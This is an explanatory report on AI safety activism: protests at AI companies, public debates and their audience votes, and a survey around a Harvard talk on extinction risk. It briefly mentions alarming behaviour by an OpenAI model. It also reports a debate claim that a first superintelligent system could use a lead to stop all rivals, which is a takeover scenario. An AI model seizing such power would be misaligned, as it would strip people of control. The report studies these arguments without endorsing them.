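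But the protests didn't necessarily cause Coxon to leave. He was on the staff when Reichstadter sat outside in 2025 and when hundreds marched in July 2026, so he may well have known about both. He left about a year after the first and two months after the second. Fortune reports that he left because he was alarmed by what he saw during his years inside the company. That experience gave him much better information about Anthropic than he could have got from a protester's sign. The influence may have run the other way in November, when his presence gave the protest a credible insider. Hubinger was answering a former colleague.

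Even if the timing fitted better, it would be poor evidence on its own. If a company has 2,000 employees and 10% leave each year, about 17 leave in an average month, so someone will nearly always leave in the weeks after a protest. Better evidence would be a departing employee who said they changed their mind during a conversation at the door, or internal messages from that week discussing the protester's arguments. Such messages sometimes reach reporters, as Lovely's article about OpenAI shows.

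Public statements by executives raise the same problem. Trazzi noted that in the week before his Thursday march, Amodei and Altman had both called for governments to help set the pace of frontier AI. Activists had wanted something like this for years, but the executives were also responding to politicians, investors, rivals and the behaviour of their own models. Anthropic faced pressure from the other side too. After it disclosed that it had passed a threshold that called for precautions against self-improving AI, many prominent supporters of faster AI development signed a statement that called the company disingenuous about safety, according to Davis. A change in Anthropic's policy now would have several possible causes.

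### The lockdown and the attack

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. Its communications team circulated three pictures of him on Slack. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity", but the company was taking precautions while it assessed the situation. OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo.

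Those instructions also make it harder for volunteers to find staff to talk to, because without badges and logos, a volunteer can't tell an engineer from someone who works next door. The Platformer reporter in 2026 could only assume that the people avoiding his eye were employees. An employee who has seen a suspect's picture on Slack also has a sensible reason to keep walking when a stranger offers a leaflet.

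On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Fortune (2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member of either group. He had, however, been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server. The attack also brought renewed scrutiny of Stop AI's earlier blockades.

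It would be unfair to blame the attack on rallies and leaflets. Thousands of people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody, and PauseAI US requires its volunteers to promise to stay nonviolent. But organisers can't choose who reads their chat server, and a warning that a company may kill everyone can reach an unstable person as easily as a calm one. Security staff can't easily tell a peaceful protester from someone dangerous at a distance, so one person's violence also makes things harder for peaceful protesters.

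### Does hostility close off conversation?

Many people who want to influence AI developers from within, or by quiet persuasion, worry that protest makes staff defensive. Raemon, who joined the listing-day protest, writes that Anthropic's employees know how hard they work on safety and how many sacrifices they make for it, so they feel misunderstood when activists accuse them of thinking the problem is easy. During the 2025 hunger strikes, one critic argued that a fast is a bad tool unless you want the public to see the other side as a villain when it refuses your demand. Someone replied that any protest implies that somebody is doing something wrong.

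Activists have tried to soften the accusation. The volunteer who had left machine learning research said PauseAI's campaign against DeepMind focused on specific promises about testing and took account of how staff would feel. Supporters of a march in San Francisco told employees that their companies had already endorsed a slowdown in principle, so they could march for a shared goal without opposing their employer. They also admitted that being photographed there might cause an employee trouble at work. Callender said in the Ukrainian report that he didn't want to give Anthropic bad publicity by doing something more radical.

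Raemon says that conversation came first and didn't change enough. Over the years he had tried to deal with Anthropic on its merits, and he still thinks Amodei has real convictions. As he understands it, the company plans to race to the most powerful AI that it can still make safe, stop there, and use that system to improve the world's position. He doesn't rule out that this could work, but he thinks Anthropic badly underestimates how hard it is to make such a system safe. He also thinks it overestimates its ability to recognise that limit and stop in time, as startup founders tend to overestimate their plans. Such optimism is normally fine, he argues, because a startup that falls short often still achieves great things, but he considers a mistake of that size unacceptable here.

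It is hard to judge from so few encounters whether hostility matters as much as critics fear. One man sitting quietly outside Anthropic got the best reception any activist reports, and a chanting crowd at OpenAI got the coldest, which fits the critics' view. But the companies differ, Callender was reporting on himself, and the crowd at OpenAI had come about a military contract. If Anthropic's staff were more worried to begin with, they might have stopped to talk to a chanting crowd too.

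Even a long, friendly talk with an activist may not change what employees do if they believe their company's models are behaving well. One commenter under Raemon's post wondered what could persuade Anthropic's employees without hard evidence that their own models are dangerous, since the most alarming behaviour known to outsiders came from an OpenAI model.

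## How have AI safety groups organised public debates?

Activists have found it easier to get politicians and academics to appear on stage than to get company staff to stop and talk. The best-documented example is an evening event that the Existential Risk Observatory organised in Amsterdam in spring 2023. The group then wrote up its methods and costs so that others could organise similar events.

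### The Amsterdam debate

The Observatory wanted to inform journalists, scientists, artists and others who shape public opinion, because they might inform many more people. It also wanted to reach politicians who could pass laws, so it put two members of parliament (MPs) on a panel with experts on existential risk from AI, hoping the experts would influence the MPs.

The organisers had already written to MPs and their assistants and had met several of them. In their experience, articles in the mainstream press, a good network and well-prepared policy proposals help to get such meetings. An MP who agrees to join a debate can learn something and may get media attention.

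The evening began with a short introduction and clips from a documentary. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the leading undergraduate textbook on AI, then spoke by video link and took questions. A panel of five followed, including the two politicians. Queeny Rajkowski, who covered digital policy and cybersecurity, belonged to the VVD, a centre-right party that was then the largest in government. Lammert van Raan, whose subjects included IT and privacy, belonged to the Party for the Animals, a smaller left-wing party, according to *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, the announcement by the venue, Pakhuis de Zwijger. The other three panellists were the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI consultant from the interior ministry and a doctoral student in AI. The moderator already knew the subject, and the organisers had sent the panellists their questions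 in advance.

Tickets were free, and all 320 seats were booked. The organisers had advertised through the venue, their own social media, a prominent Dutch newsletter and WhatsApp groups for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Part of the audience probably agreed with the organisers before Russell spoke.

Excluding staff time, the event cost less than €2,000, mostly for the venue, or at most €6.25 a seat. Staff time cost much more. The Observatory estimates that the event took two senior people roughly four weeks of full-time work, spread over about three months, which could mean four weeks in total or four weeks each. At 40 hours a week, that is half an hour or an hour of senior work per seat. If that work costs €40 an hour, the full cost was about €26 or €46 a seat. But the organisers cared much more about the two MPs than about most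 of the seats, and the staff time comes to between two and four weeks per MP.

Both MPs then asked for another meeting with the Observatory and the other panellists, and one proposed "what politics should do" as the topic. A journalist in the audience said that existential risk from AI "is now suddenly a thing". Another journalist interviewed Russell, and the organisers expected a leading newspaper to print the interview.

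The organisers saw or heard all of this themselves. They also concluded that the debate had opened the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, for most of those who attended. That is a guess about what attendees thought, and the organisers report no survey to support it. The requests for a meeting are better evidence, since a meeting takes up a politician's time, though an MP can ask for one out of courtesy. ControlAI looks for firmer evidence from the lawmakers it briefs, in the form of public support for its statement on extinction risk. More than 100 British parliamentarians had given that support by February 2026, according to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026).

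The Observatory thought its two MPs were open to the idea directly after the debate but probably didn't understand it thoroughly. It expected AI risk to remain one of fifty issues they dealt with. It hoped they would make time for more experts and use what they learned in questions and motions, which Parliament publishes.

### What the two politicians did next

Van Raan's questions to the government about AI focused on privacy. On 1 May 2023 he asked about Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and what they meant for the Netherlands, according to a notice delaying the government's answer, *Uitstelbericht Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT in Italië* (Rijksoverheid, 2023). On 8 June he asked fifteen more questions, based largely on a magazine article about the data behind ChatGPT, in *Vragen van het lid Van Raan (PvdD) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Van Raan, 2023). He asked about leaked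 tax returns, newspapers' copyright and the fact that men write most of Wikipedia, and he wanted the privacy regulator to consider blocking ChatGPT. None of the fifteen questions was about extinction or losing control of AI. He lost his seat at the end of that year.

Rajkowski's record looks more promising. In October 2023 she and another MP, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, asked the government to study whether a Dutch advisory body could help it respond to AI developments that can't wait for new laws. They justified the idea by pointing to the country's existing cybersecurity council and to similar plans elsewhere in Europe (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023, *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*). The motion doesn't mention existential risk, though an advisory body could well look at it.

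Rajkowski pressed for an AI council again in June 2024, after current and former OpenAI employees published a letter calling the company reckless. The letter listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. In her questions, printed in Rajkowski and Adriaansens (2024), *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, she named inequality and disinformation and asked which other dangers the minister saw. She did not mention extinction, even though the letter raised it and she had shared a stage with specialists in extinction risk. That summer her party moved her to the asylum and migration portfolio. In September 2025, two other MPs were still asking the government to set up an AI council, in Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*.

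It's also hard to credit the debate with what Rajkowski did do, because she was already working on AI before it took place. On 28 March 2023, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) proposed in a joint motion that the cabinet list the harm AI might do to Dutch society and talk to organisations about reducing the risks. That same week, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, called for more research on AI safety, and Leijten (2023), in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris*, asked the government about the warning by hundreds of prominent technology figures. ChatGPT and the open letter had evidently drawn parliament's attention to AI before the Amsterdam debate.

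Loss of control did reach a Dutch motion a year later, when *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, 2024) named the risk that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems, alongside cyber sabotage and mass surveillance. Six Dijkstra hadn't been on the panel, but he may have picked up the idea from someone who had. The follow-up meetings may also have done some good. Parliamentary papers wouldn't show either effect, because they don't record private conversations. But if the debate changed what these two politicians were willing to say about extinction, the change doesn't appear in their motions and questions. Within about fifteen months neither was working on AI policy, which is a risk for any group that spends weeks on an individual MP.

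### Three other formats

The student effective altruism society at University College London (UCL) held a debate on 20 February 2024 on whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. Chris Watkins, a computer science professor, and Reuben Adams, a doctoral student who hosts a podcast on AI, argued that it is. Their opponents included Jack Stilgoe, a professor who studies science and technology. One of the organisers reported in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate* (Harrison, 2024) that 60 to 70 people came, about ten times as many as usual. He thought this was mainly because a debate is more entertaining than a talk or a workshop.

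The event page, He and Harrison's *AI Safety Debate* (2024), lists 130 registered guests, about twice as many as attended. Free tickets are easy to ignore, and the Observatory's were also free. If half of the Amsterdam tickets also went unused, the cost per attendee was double the cost per seat.

Someone asked the UCL audience who thought AI was an existential risk, and Harrison remembers about two thirds of the students raising their hands. He guessed that fewer than a quarter had read much about AI safety and that perhaps a fifth had heard of effective altruism. These guesses suggest that the event reached beyond the society's own members. We can't tell from the show of hands whether the speakers changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the same question at the start. From conversations afterwards, Harrison had the impression that people found the use of AI to make biological weapons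 the most convincing danger.

PauseAI UK instead arranged a debate with Debate London, a social enterprise that teaches people to debate and already has an audience for its free weekly public debates. It was scheduled for 9 June 2026 at the English-Speaking Union in Mayfair, with the motion "This House Believes AI Development Poses The Greatest Threat To Humanity". According to PauseAI UK's *Is AI Really Humanity's Greatest Threat?*, a professional in AI or AI activism would lead each team of three, with two trained debaters in support. Debate London normally assigns its speakers a side. The audience questions them and votes, and the speakers wait until the end to say what they really think and whether preparing the case changed their minds.

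Regulars at a weekly debating night haven't come because they already worry about AI, so they are probably closer to the general public than the audience at a talk eight days earlier. At that event, listed by PauseAI and held at a pub in east London, PauseAI UK's director argued that superhuman AI would endanger all life on Earth. Assigning sides also makes it harder to dismiss a speaker as a fanatic or an industry shill. But a debater who has only just learned the sceptical case may miss objections that a sceptical researcher would raise. Neither group seems to have published the turnout or the vote. A vote on this motion would have been hard to interpret anyway, since someone who takes extinction by AI seriously may still think nuclear war is the greater threat.

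Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, debated a series of audience members on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for people who write and read blogs, many of them about AI. He copied the format of *Surrounded*, a series by the media company Jubilee in which one person faces a circle of opponents. Shapira (2026) allotted 15 minutes to each of the three claims in his case that AI would lead to human extinction: godlike AI is coming soon, nobody will align the first superintelligent systems with human interests, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Challengers came up one at a time, and a producer called the next one once half the audience had raised their flags.

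People used the flags only to decide who should speak, and nobody voted on the claims. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, because some people were probably raising them at his own answers. Most turns lasted between two and five minutes, which kept the debate lively but cut off some arguments. For example, a challenger named Ishan said he saw no good evidence that AI would tend towards killing people, and people raised their flags just as Shapira began to reply.

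The format worked badly for the first claim, which was too vague to refute. One man argued that godlike AI might need more electricity than the world can supply and wouldn't arrive before 2032. Shapira replied that he considered 2032 soon, and later said the same of 2050.

It worked much better for the third claim. Shapira argued that if many rivals each controlled an obedient superintelligence, they would fall into an unstable arms race that humanity wouldn't survive. A challenger called William pointed out that the first company to build superintelligence might be a month or more ahead of the rest, and that a godlike system could use that time to stop all the others. The next two challengers pressed the same point. Shapira said he had been assuming at least five rival powers. When one of the two asked whether the leader's advantage was likely to grow, Shapira said, "I haven't thought about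 it." In about ten minutes, three strangers had found an assumption he hadn't defended. This doesn't refute his case, since he offered the third claim only to people who reject the second.

| Event | Who argued against the warning | What the audience could do | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, spring 2023 | No invited sceptic | Ask questions | 320 free tickets taken |
| UCL, February 2024 | A team including Jack Stilgoe | Watch; one show of hands | 60–70 |
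| LessOnline, 6 June 2026 | Volunteers from the audience | Challenge the speaker; vote to change challengers | Not published |
| Debate London, 9 June 2026 | A team assigned to oppose the motion | Question the speakers; vote on the motion | Not published |

### Should organisers invite a sceptic?

Several attendees of the Amsterdam debate told the organisers that they would have preferred more of a debate, because most of the panel agreed. The Observatory had left sceptics out on purpose because it feared that including one would make its goals harder to achieve, and it argued that people could already hear the opposing view in many other debates and articles. A reader of its account suggested calling such an evening a "discussion", which would be more accurate.

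The fear is reasonable, because an MP who watches two professors contradict each other may decide to do nothing until they agree. Sceptics can also persuade an audience, as they did by a small margin at the Munk Debate in Toronto, which *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* discusses. But politicians will eventually hear the objections, perhaps from a company's lobbyist, and an MP who has already heard a good reply is better prepared for that meeting. Neither Rajkowski nor Van Raan went on to raise extinction in the motions and questions described above, so it isn't clear that keeping the panel friendly helped much.

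The Observatory's advice about risk is also a little inconsistent. It tells other groups to err on the side of holding debates, on the grounds that a badly organised one will have less impact but do no harm. Yet it thinks that inviting prominent sceptics might increase the risk, which implies that a debate can do harm. A group with an inexperienced speaker should worry about that more than the advice suggests.

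Its other argument, that the opposing view gets plenty of attention elsewhere, is true of the Dutch press. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), an article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, gave a lot of space to critics such as Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist in Delft who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and helps technology companies avoid regulation. But the people in the hall may not have read such criticism or heard anyone answer it. The article also shows what can happen when critics have to make their case elsewhere. It portrayed the movement as a powerful lobby and noted that the Observatory's funder, Jaan Tallinn, partly owned Anthropic. A group would be harder to portray that way if it regularly invited critics like Dobbe to speak at its own events.

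The London students' experience favours inviting sceptics, but it is only one evening. Harrison may be right that the argument drew the crowd, but the professors, the topic or better advertising could also have done so. A tenfold increase is also easier when a normal event attracts six or seven people. The Observatory filled a much larger hall without a sceptic, so a famous speaker may work at least as well as a debate. Student groups that can't get Stuart Russell may still find a debate more practical.

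Harrison had worried that the debate would polarise people, but the speakers agreed that AI could transform the world, that misuse is a serious danger, and that governments should regulate AI and developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. When someone argued that extinction is a distraction from present harms, Adams replied that such tests could address both concerns, and Stilgoe seemed surprised. Nobody would have had a reason to make that point on a panel where everyone already worried about extinction. The speakers continued to disagree about whether AI might escape human control.

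Harrison admits that the debate might have gone differently with opponents who want AI developed as fast as possible. The choice of sceptic probably matters more than whether to include one. Someone like Stilgoe or Dobbe, who wants AI regulated for reasons other than extinction risk, could show an MP that action makes sense even if experts never agree about that risk, whereas an opponent of all regulation would give the MP a reason to wait.

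Even the first kind of sceptic may refuse to cooperate. Van Heezik describes a Dutch petition from June 2023 that urged politicians to take control of AI. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, emphasised existential risk more in his first draft, then shifted the focus to bias, disinformation and privacy because he expected more people to sign. Two of the country's best-known digital rights organisations turned it down because it still mentioned existential risk.

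## What do audience votes at AI risk debates show?

AI safety groups don't seem to have published before-and-after votes from any debate they organised themselves. The figures people quote come from professional debating series, which put well-known experts on stage and count votes partly for drama. The best-known result comes from Toronto in June 2023, where the side arguing that AI is an existential threat lost, although almost two thirds of voters still agreed with it.

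### How a side wins

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains how the debate series Intelligence Squared US picks a winner. The side with the larger swing wins, as is usual in Oxford-style debates, but people can also vote undecided. Both sides can therefore gain, because undecided voters often pick a side by the end. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one side gained 20 points and the other gained 5.

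Under this rule, a side can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. Suppose 80 people in a room of 100 reject a motion beforehand, 10 accept it and 10 are undecided. Afterwards, 75 reject it and 25 accept it. The speakers for the motion win because they have gained 15 points and their opponents have lost 5. Counting only the final votes would be worse, because it would mostly reward the side the audience agreed with before the debate.

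A swing is also a net figure, so changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 people vote, with no undecided option, and support for a motion falls from 67 to 64. Perhaps only three people changed their minds. But the votes could also have moved like this:

| | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| For beforehand | 52 | 15 | 67 |
| Against beforehand | 12 | 21 | 33 |
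| Total afterwards | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Here 27 people changed their minds, but the same three-point swing could have come from as few as 3 changes or as many as 69. The speakers for the motion lost the debate, yet they won over 12 of the 33 people who disagreed with them (36%), while their opponents won over 15 of 67 (22%).

Real audiences move in both directions. Intelligence Squared has recorded individual changes of vote since 2012, and *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 of its debates, describes one from June 2018 on whether safe spaces are dangerous. Support for the motion fell from 57% to 56%. The switching rates imply that about 15 in every 100 voters went from for to against and 11 went the other way. Counting moves into or out of the undecided group, roughly four in ten voters changed their answer. The side against the motion won, although the side for it converted a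 larger share of both the undecided voters and those who had disagreed with it. In five of the other debates, the winning side also converted a smaller share of both groups than the losing side did.

### The Munk Debate

A charitable foundation runs the Munk Debates series in Toronto. On 22 June 2023 the series filled Roy Thomson Hall for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a joint winner of computing's Turing Award with Bengio, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute.

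The fullest account of the evening is *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, by Karl von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Tegmark put the risk above 10%. Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far away but had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible but compared the danger to an asteroid wiping us out, arguing that people wouldn't build such a system unless it was safe. Mitchell considered the idea science fiction that drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

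Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds during the debate, and 92% said yes. The moderator thought this might be a record for the series.

The electronic system then broke down during the closing vote, so the moderator asked for a show of hands but apparently couldn't see a clear majority. A result of 61% to 39% appeared on the screen at some point, though it may have been a fault or a partial count. The organisers asked the audience to vote by email instead, and later published a final count of 64% for and 36% against.

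As a result, people have reported the swing as six, four or three points. The six-point figure comes from the screen. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose* includes a reader's comment that gives four points, and the figure also appears in *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week. The commenter's explanation is rounding, which works because a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, even though the rounded percentages differ by three. The official results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives "-3%", so three points is the figure to use.

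The three-point swing against the motion is a net figure, so more than three people in a hundred may have changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) overlooked this in a summary published six days later, which claimed that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That would be true only if nobody had moved towards the motion.

The email vote creates a bigger problem, since nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If half of the opponents answered the email but only 44% of the supporters did, the email vote would come out 64% in favour. A small difference in response rates could therefore account for the whole swing. It could also have hidden a larger loss, because von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a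 tie.

Electronic counts can also fail in less obvious ways. In 2018 Munk Debates announced that Steve Bannon had won its audience over to populism, but corrected itself the next day, saying there had been no net change.

### Why did the warning lose support?

One commenter on von Wendt's account thought the change hardly needed explaining, because it was tiny and most of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. Von Wendt assumed that the two had been less convincing than he hoped, and he looked for reasons in how the four speakers came across. In his view, Bengio and Tegmark held almost the same position, while Mitchell was so dismissive that LeCun seemed like the sensible moderate, although LeCun also rejected the motion. Von Wendt suggested pairing Bengio next time with someone more extreme, such as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate. He called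 this theory highly speculative, and no evidence from the voters supports it.

He also thought the sceptics' case was easier to follow. Most people have heard that every generation fears new technology, but few have heard the argument that a very capable AI would seek power whatever its goal. Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had better arguments and complained that Tegmark relied on appeals to authority. This commenter still moved towards Bengio's position, because they already knew the sceptics' arguments. The detailed objections may have been newer to the audience in the hall, since by June 2023 the press had explained the case for worrying at some length.

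Other viewers blamed missed replies. When Mitchell said that a superintelligent system would obviously not misinterpret our goals, Bengio and Tegmark could have answered that it might understand them perfectly and not care. Research on Intelligence Squared gives this explanation some support. Zhang and colleagues found that the winners of 108 debates took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion, mostly to challenge them. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which studied the same series, found that winners also tend to steer the discussion towards topics where they are strong and their opponents weak, as Mitchell tried to do with present harms. But these tendencies are modest. The best version of Zhang and colleagues' model picked the winner only 65% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

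The simplest explanation, which would apply to a debate on any topic, is that a side that starts with most of the audience has more supporters to lose and fewer people to win over. If 9% of each camp in Toronto had switched, about six voters in every hundred would have left Bengio and Tegmark and three would have joined them. That would give exactly the official result, even though both sides were equally persuasive.

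Other debates show the same pattern. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson looked at 27 debates and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. He guessed that an idea seems more plausible after it has been given half of a long, high-profile event. Audiences may also sympathize with the underdog, though Intelligence Squared keeps its first count secret until the debate is over, so its audiences may not know which side that is. In *Winning a Debate*, the side supporting the motion began with at least 60% of the vote in seven debates and lost six of them. This is a small sample, and sides opposing the motion that began with a large majority did not usually lose.

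Hanson concluded that the favourite should avoid debating. By the same reasoning, an AI safety group that wants a large swing should look for a sceptical audience, and its own mailing list would bring a sympathetic one. But a group that mainly wants people to hear the argument has no reason to care who wins.

People may also have misunderstood the motion. One viewer noticed that the speakers didn't explain what an existential risk is until well into the debate. Some of the 67% may have first voted for the motion out of a general unease about AI, without believing that it posed an existential risk, and then voted against it once they realised that the motion was about everyone dying.

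### Other recorded votes

The Toronto debate is the only one on extinction for which both votes are available. The Soho Forum, a New York debating series, took up a similar motion in November 2023. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued that AI threatens humanity's survival, and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe argued that it doesn't. Neither the event page from the Soho Forum (2023) nor Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* gives the vote. Reason's version of the motion, unlike the event page's, adds that government must address the threat, so someone who feared extinction but distrusted government might have voted against it.

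The other motions in the table are about AI in general. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Subject | Motion, shortened | Series and date | Before | After | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI research poses an existential threat | Munk Debates, 22 June 2023 | 67% for, 33% against | 64% for, 36% against | — |
| Extinction | AI threatens humanity's survival and government must act | Soho Forum, 14 November 2023 | — | — | — |
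| AI in general | Don't trust the promises of AI | Intelligence Squared US, date not given | 30% for, 41% against, 29% undecided | 59% for, 30% against, 11% undecided | Hall: —; online: 144 |
| AI in general | AI will do more harm than good | Cambridge Union, 21 November 2019 | — | 52.1% against | Audience of 300 |
| AI in general | Truth will survive AI | The Free Press, date not given | 68% for | — | — |
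| AI in general | AI will bring enormous net benefits to nearly everyone | Soho Forum, podcast of 30 January 2026 | — | — | — |

The Intelligence Squared debate on the promises of AI produced by far the largest swing in the table, and it went to the critics of AI. That result doesn't show that warnings about extinction persuaded the audience. According to Vice, Andrew Keen argued that nobody knows what people will do when machines take most of the jobs. His partner, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, said that people had attached a kind of religion to AI that had little to do with the research. A listener who agreed with Lanier might well become more sceptical of talk about superintelligence.

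The result of the same debate also depended heavily on who voted. In the hall, the critics finished with almost twice as many votes as their opponents, but 87 of the 144 online voters sided with the optimists.

At the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, an IBM system presented opening arguments for both sides before the human speakers took over. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reports only a final vote, so readers cannot tell whether the speakers changed anyone's mind. One speaker, the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, argued that AI would do more harm than good, although he personally thought it could do "tremendous good".

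Two other general debates add even less evidence. The Free Press reported that 68% of its live audience began on the optimists' side, which would have given the optimists the same disadvantage as Bengio and Tegmark. In the Soho Forum (2026) debate, Perry Metzger, who promised enormous benefits from AI, faced the journalist Brian Merchant. They debated whether nearly everyone will gain from AI, so even a heavy defeat for Metzger would be little evidence of fear of extinction.

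### How large swings usually are

Three points is a small swing for an expert debate. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) covers all 119 debates the series had held since 2006. It leaves out undecided voters, which makes its figures comparable with Toronto's two-way vote, and finds that the winning side gained 10.3 points on average. The median was 15.3 points for science and technology and 7.6 for politics. Part of the average gain is automatic, because whichever side gains counts as the winner, so even random answers would produce a positive average. On Drutman's measure, the critics of AI's promises gained about 24 points.

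Munk audiences seem harder to persuade. Of the 33 Munk debates scored between 2008 and November 2026, 14 ended with a swing of three points or fewer, and the median swing was six points. So the Toronto result was fairly typical for the series, even though 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds.

Drutman suggests that opinions on science and technology move more because audiences know less about them and can't follow a political party's position. This is encouraging for anyone with a good argument about AI risk, but it also means the next good speaker may move the same people back. He also found that popular positions tended to lose support, most clearly on science and technology. He warns that the audiences choose to attend and don't represent the public, and *Winning on the Merits* notes that they are also better educated than most audiences for public debates.

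The swing also doesn't measure changes in opinion that leave a person's vote the same. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that he often met people who had voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. An AI safety group might reasonably count that as success, especially with people who had previously thought extinction by AI was a silly idea.

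### Tactical votes and what happens later

A supporter of either side can cheat by voting for the other side before the debate and honestly afterwards. Suppose a room of 100 is evenly divided and nobody changes their mind. If two supporters of the motion pretend to oppose it in the first vote, the count moves from 48–52 to 50–50, a four-point swing towards the motion.

Before a Soho Forum debate on 8 December, the side arguing against the motion published a newsletter post suggesting that readers game the vote, and then won by 2.43 points. The forum's director, Gene Epstein, found no evidence that the post had affected the result, but the forum's website marks the result as "open to question". In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, he says he thinks most people vote sincerely and that cheating on the two sides tends to cancel out. He still treats any margin below five points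 as a tie, as in 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

In Toronto, one side lost three points and the other gained three, so the gap between their swings was six points, just above Epstein's threshold. But the Soho Forum's app counts only people who vote both times, so its two counts come from the same people. An email vote with an unknown number of replies needs a much wider allowance for error.

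Even an accurate count would record only what people thought as they left, and none of these series appears to have asked its audience again weeks later. One reader of Hanson's post suspected that people who vote right after a debate are really reporting which side's arguments they remember best, and suggested asking them again after a week or a month.

Research on elections gives some reason to think the effect will fade or was never large. Poynter (2020) describes a Harvard Business School study of 61 elections in nine countries, with 172,000 respondents. It found that voters who changed their minds about a candidate didn't do so because of televised debates. But voters usually know a lot about the candidates already, and many are loyal to a party, so a debate about AI could easily have more effect than one between politicians. Munk Debates had already emailed its audience for the closing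 vote, so it could have checked with little effort whether the effect lasted by sending the same question again a month later.

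## Do talks and short texts change how people rate the risk from AI?

Talks and short texts usually change how people rate the risk from AI, at least for the next few minutes. A debate vote shows only which side a person is on, but a survey can also record a change in how high they rate the risk, such as from 10% before a talk to 30% after it. Campaigners, or people who share their worries, ran many of the surveys on AI risk, and most of the surveys collected the second rating as soon as people had finished listening or reading.

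### The Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed results for a live event. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing on objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether AI systems that learn from human writing might be easier to keep safe because they are better placed to understand what people value. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

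The audience filled in an anonymous online survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares calculated averages by counting each answer as the middle of its range, so "40–60%" became 50%.

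The first survey received 129 responses and the second received 113, and 89 people answered both. About half of those 89 worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. The mean estimate among the 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 (61%) did not change it.

Most of the audience ended the evening with the same estimate they started with, but those who raised theirs often raised it a lot. The 29 who did so must have gone up by more than 21 points on average to lift the mean that much. The midpoints of neighbouring ranges are at most 20 points apart, so some of the 29 must have moved up two ranges or more.

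The paper also reports a larger change, a rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70%. The median is the middle answer, here the 45th of 89 when ranked from lowest to highest. It was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards, and the paper's figures are the midpoints of those ranges. Because people chose from ranges, the median couldn't rise from 50% by less than 20 points. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more at the start, one person moving from 40–60% to 60–80% would have raised the median from 50% to 70%, but the mean by only 0.2 points. If people had written down exact numbers, the median might have gone from 58% to 62%.

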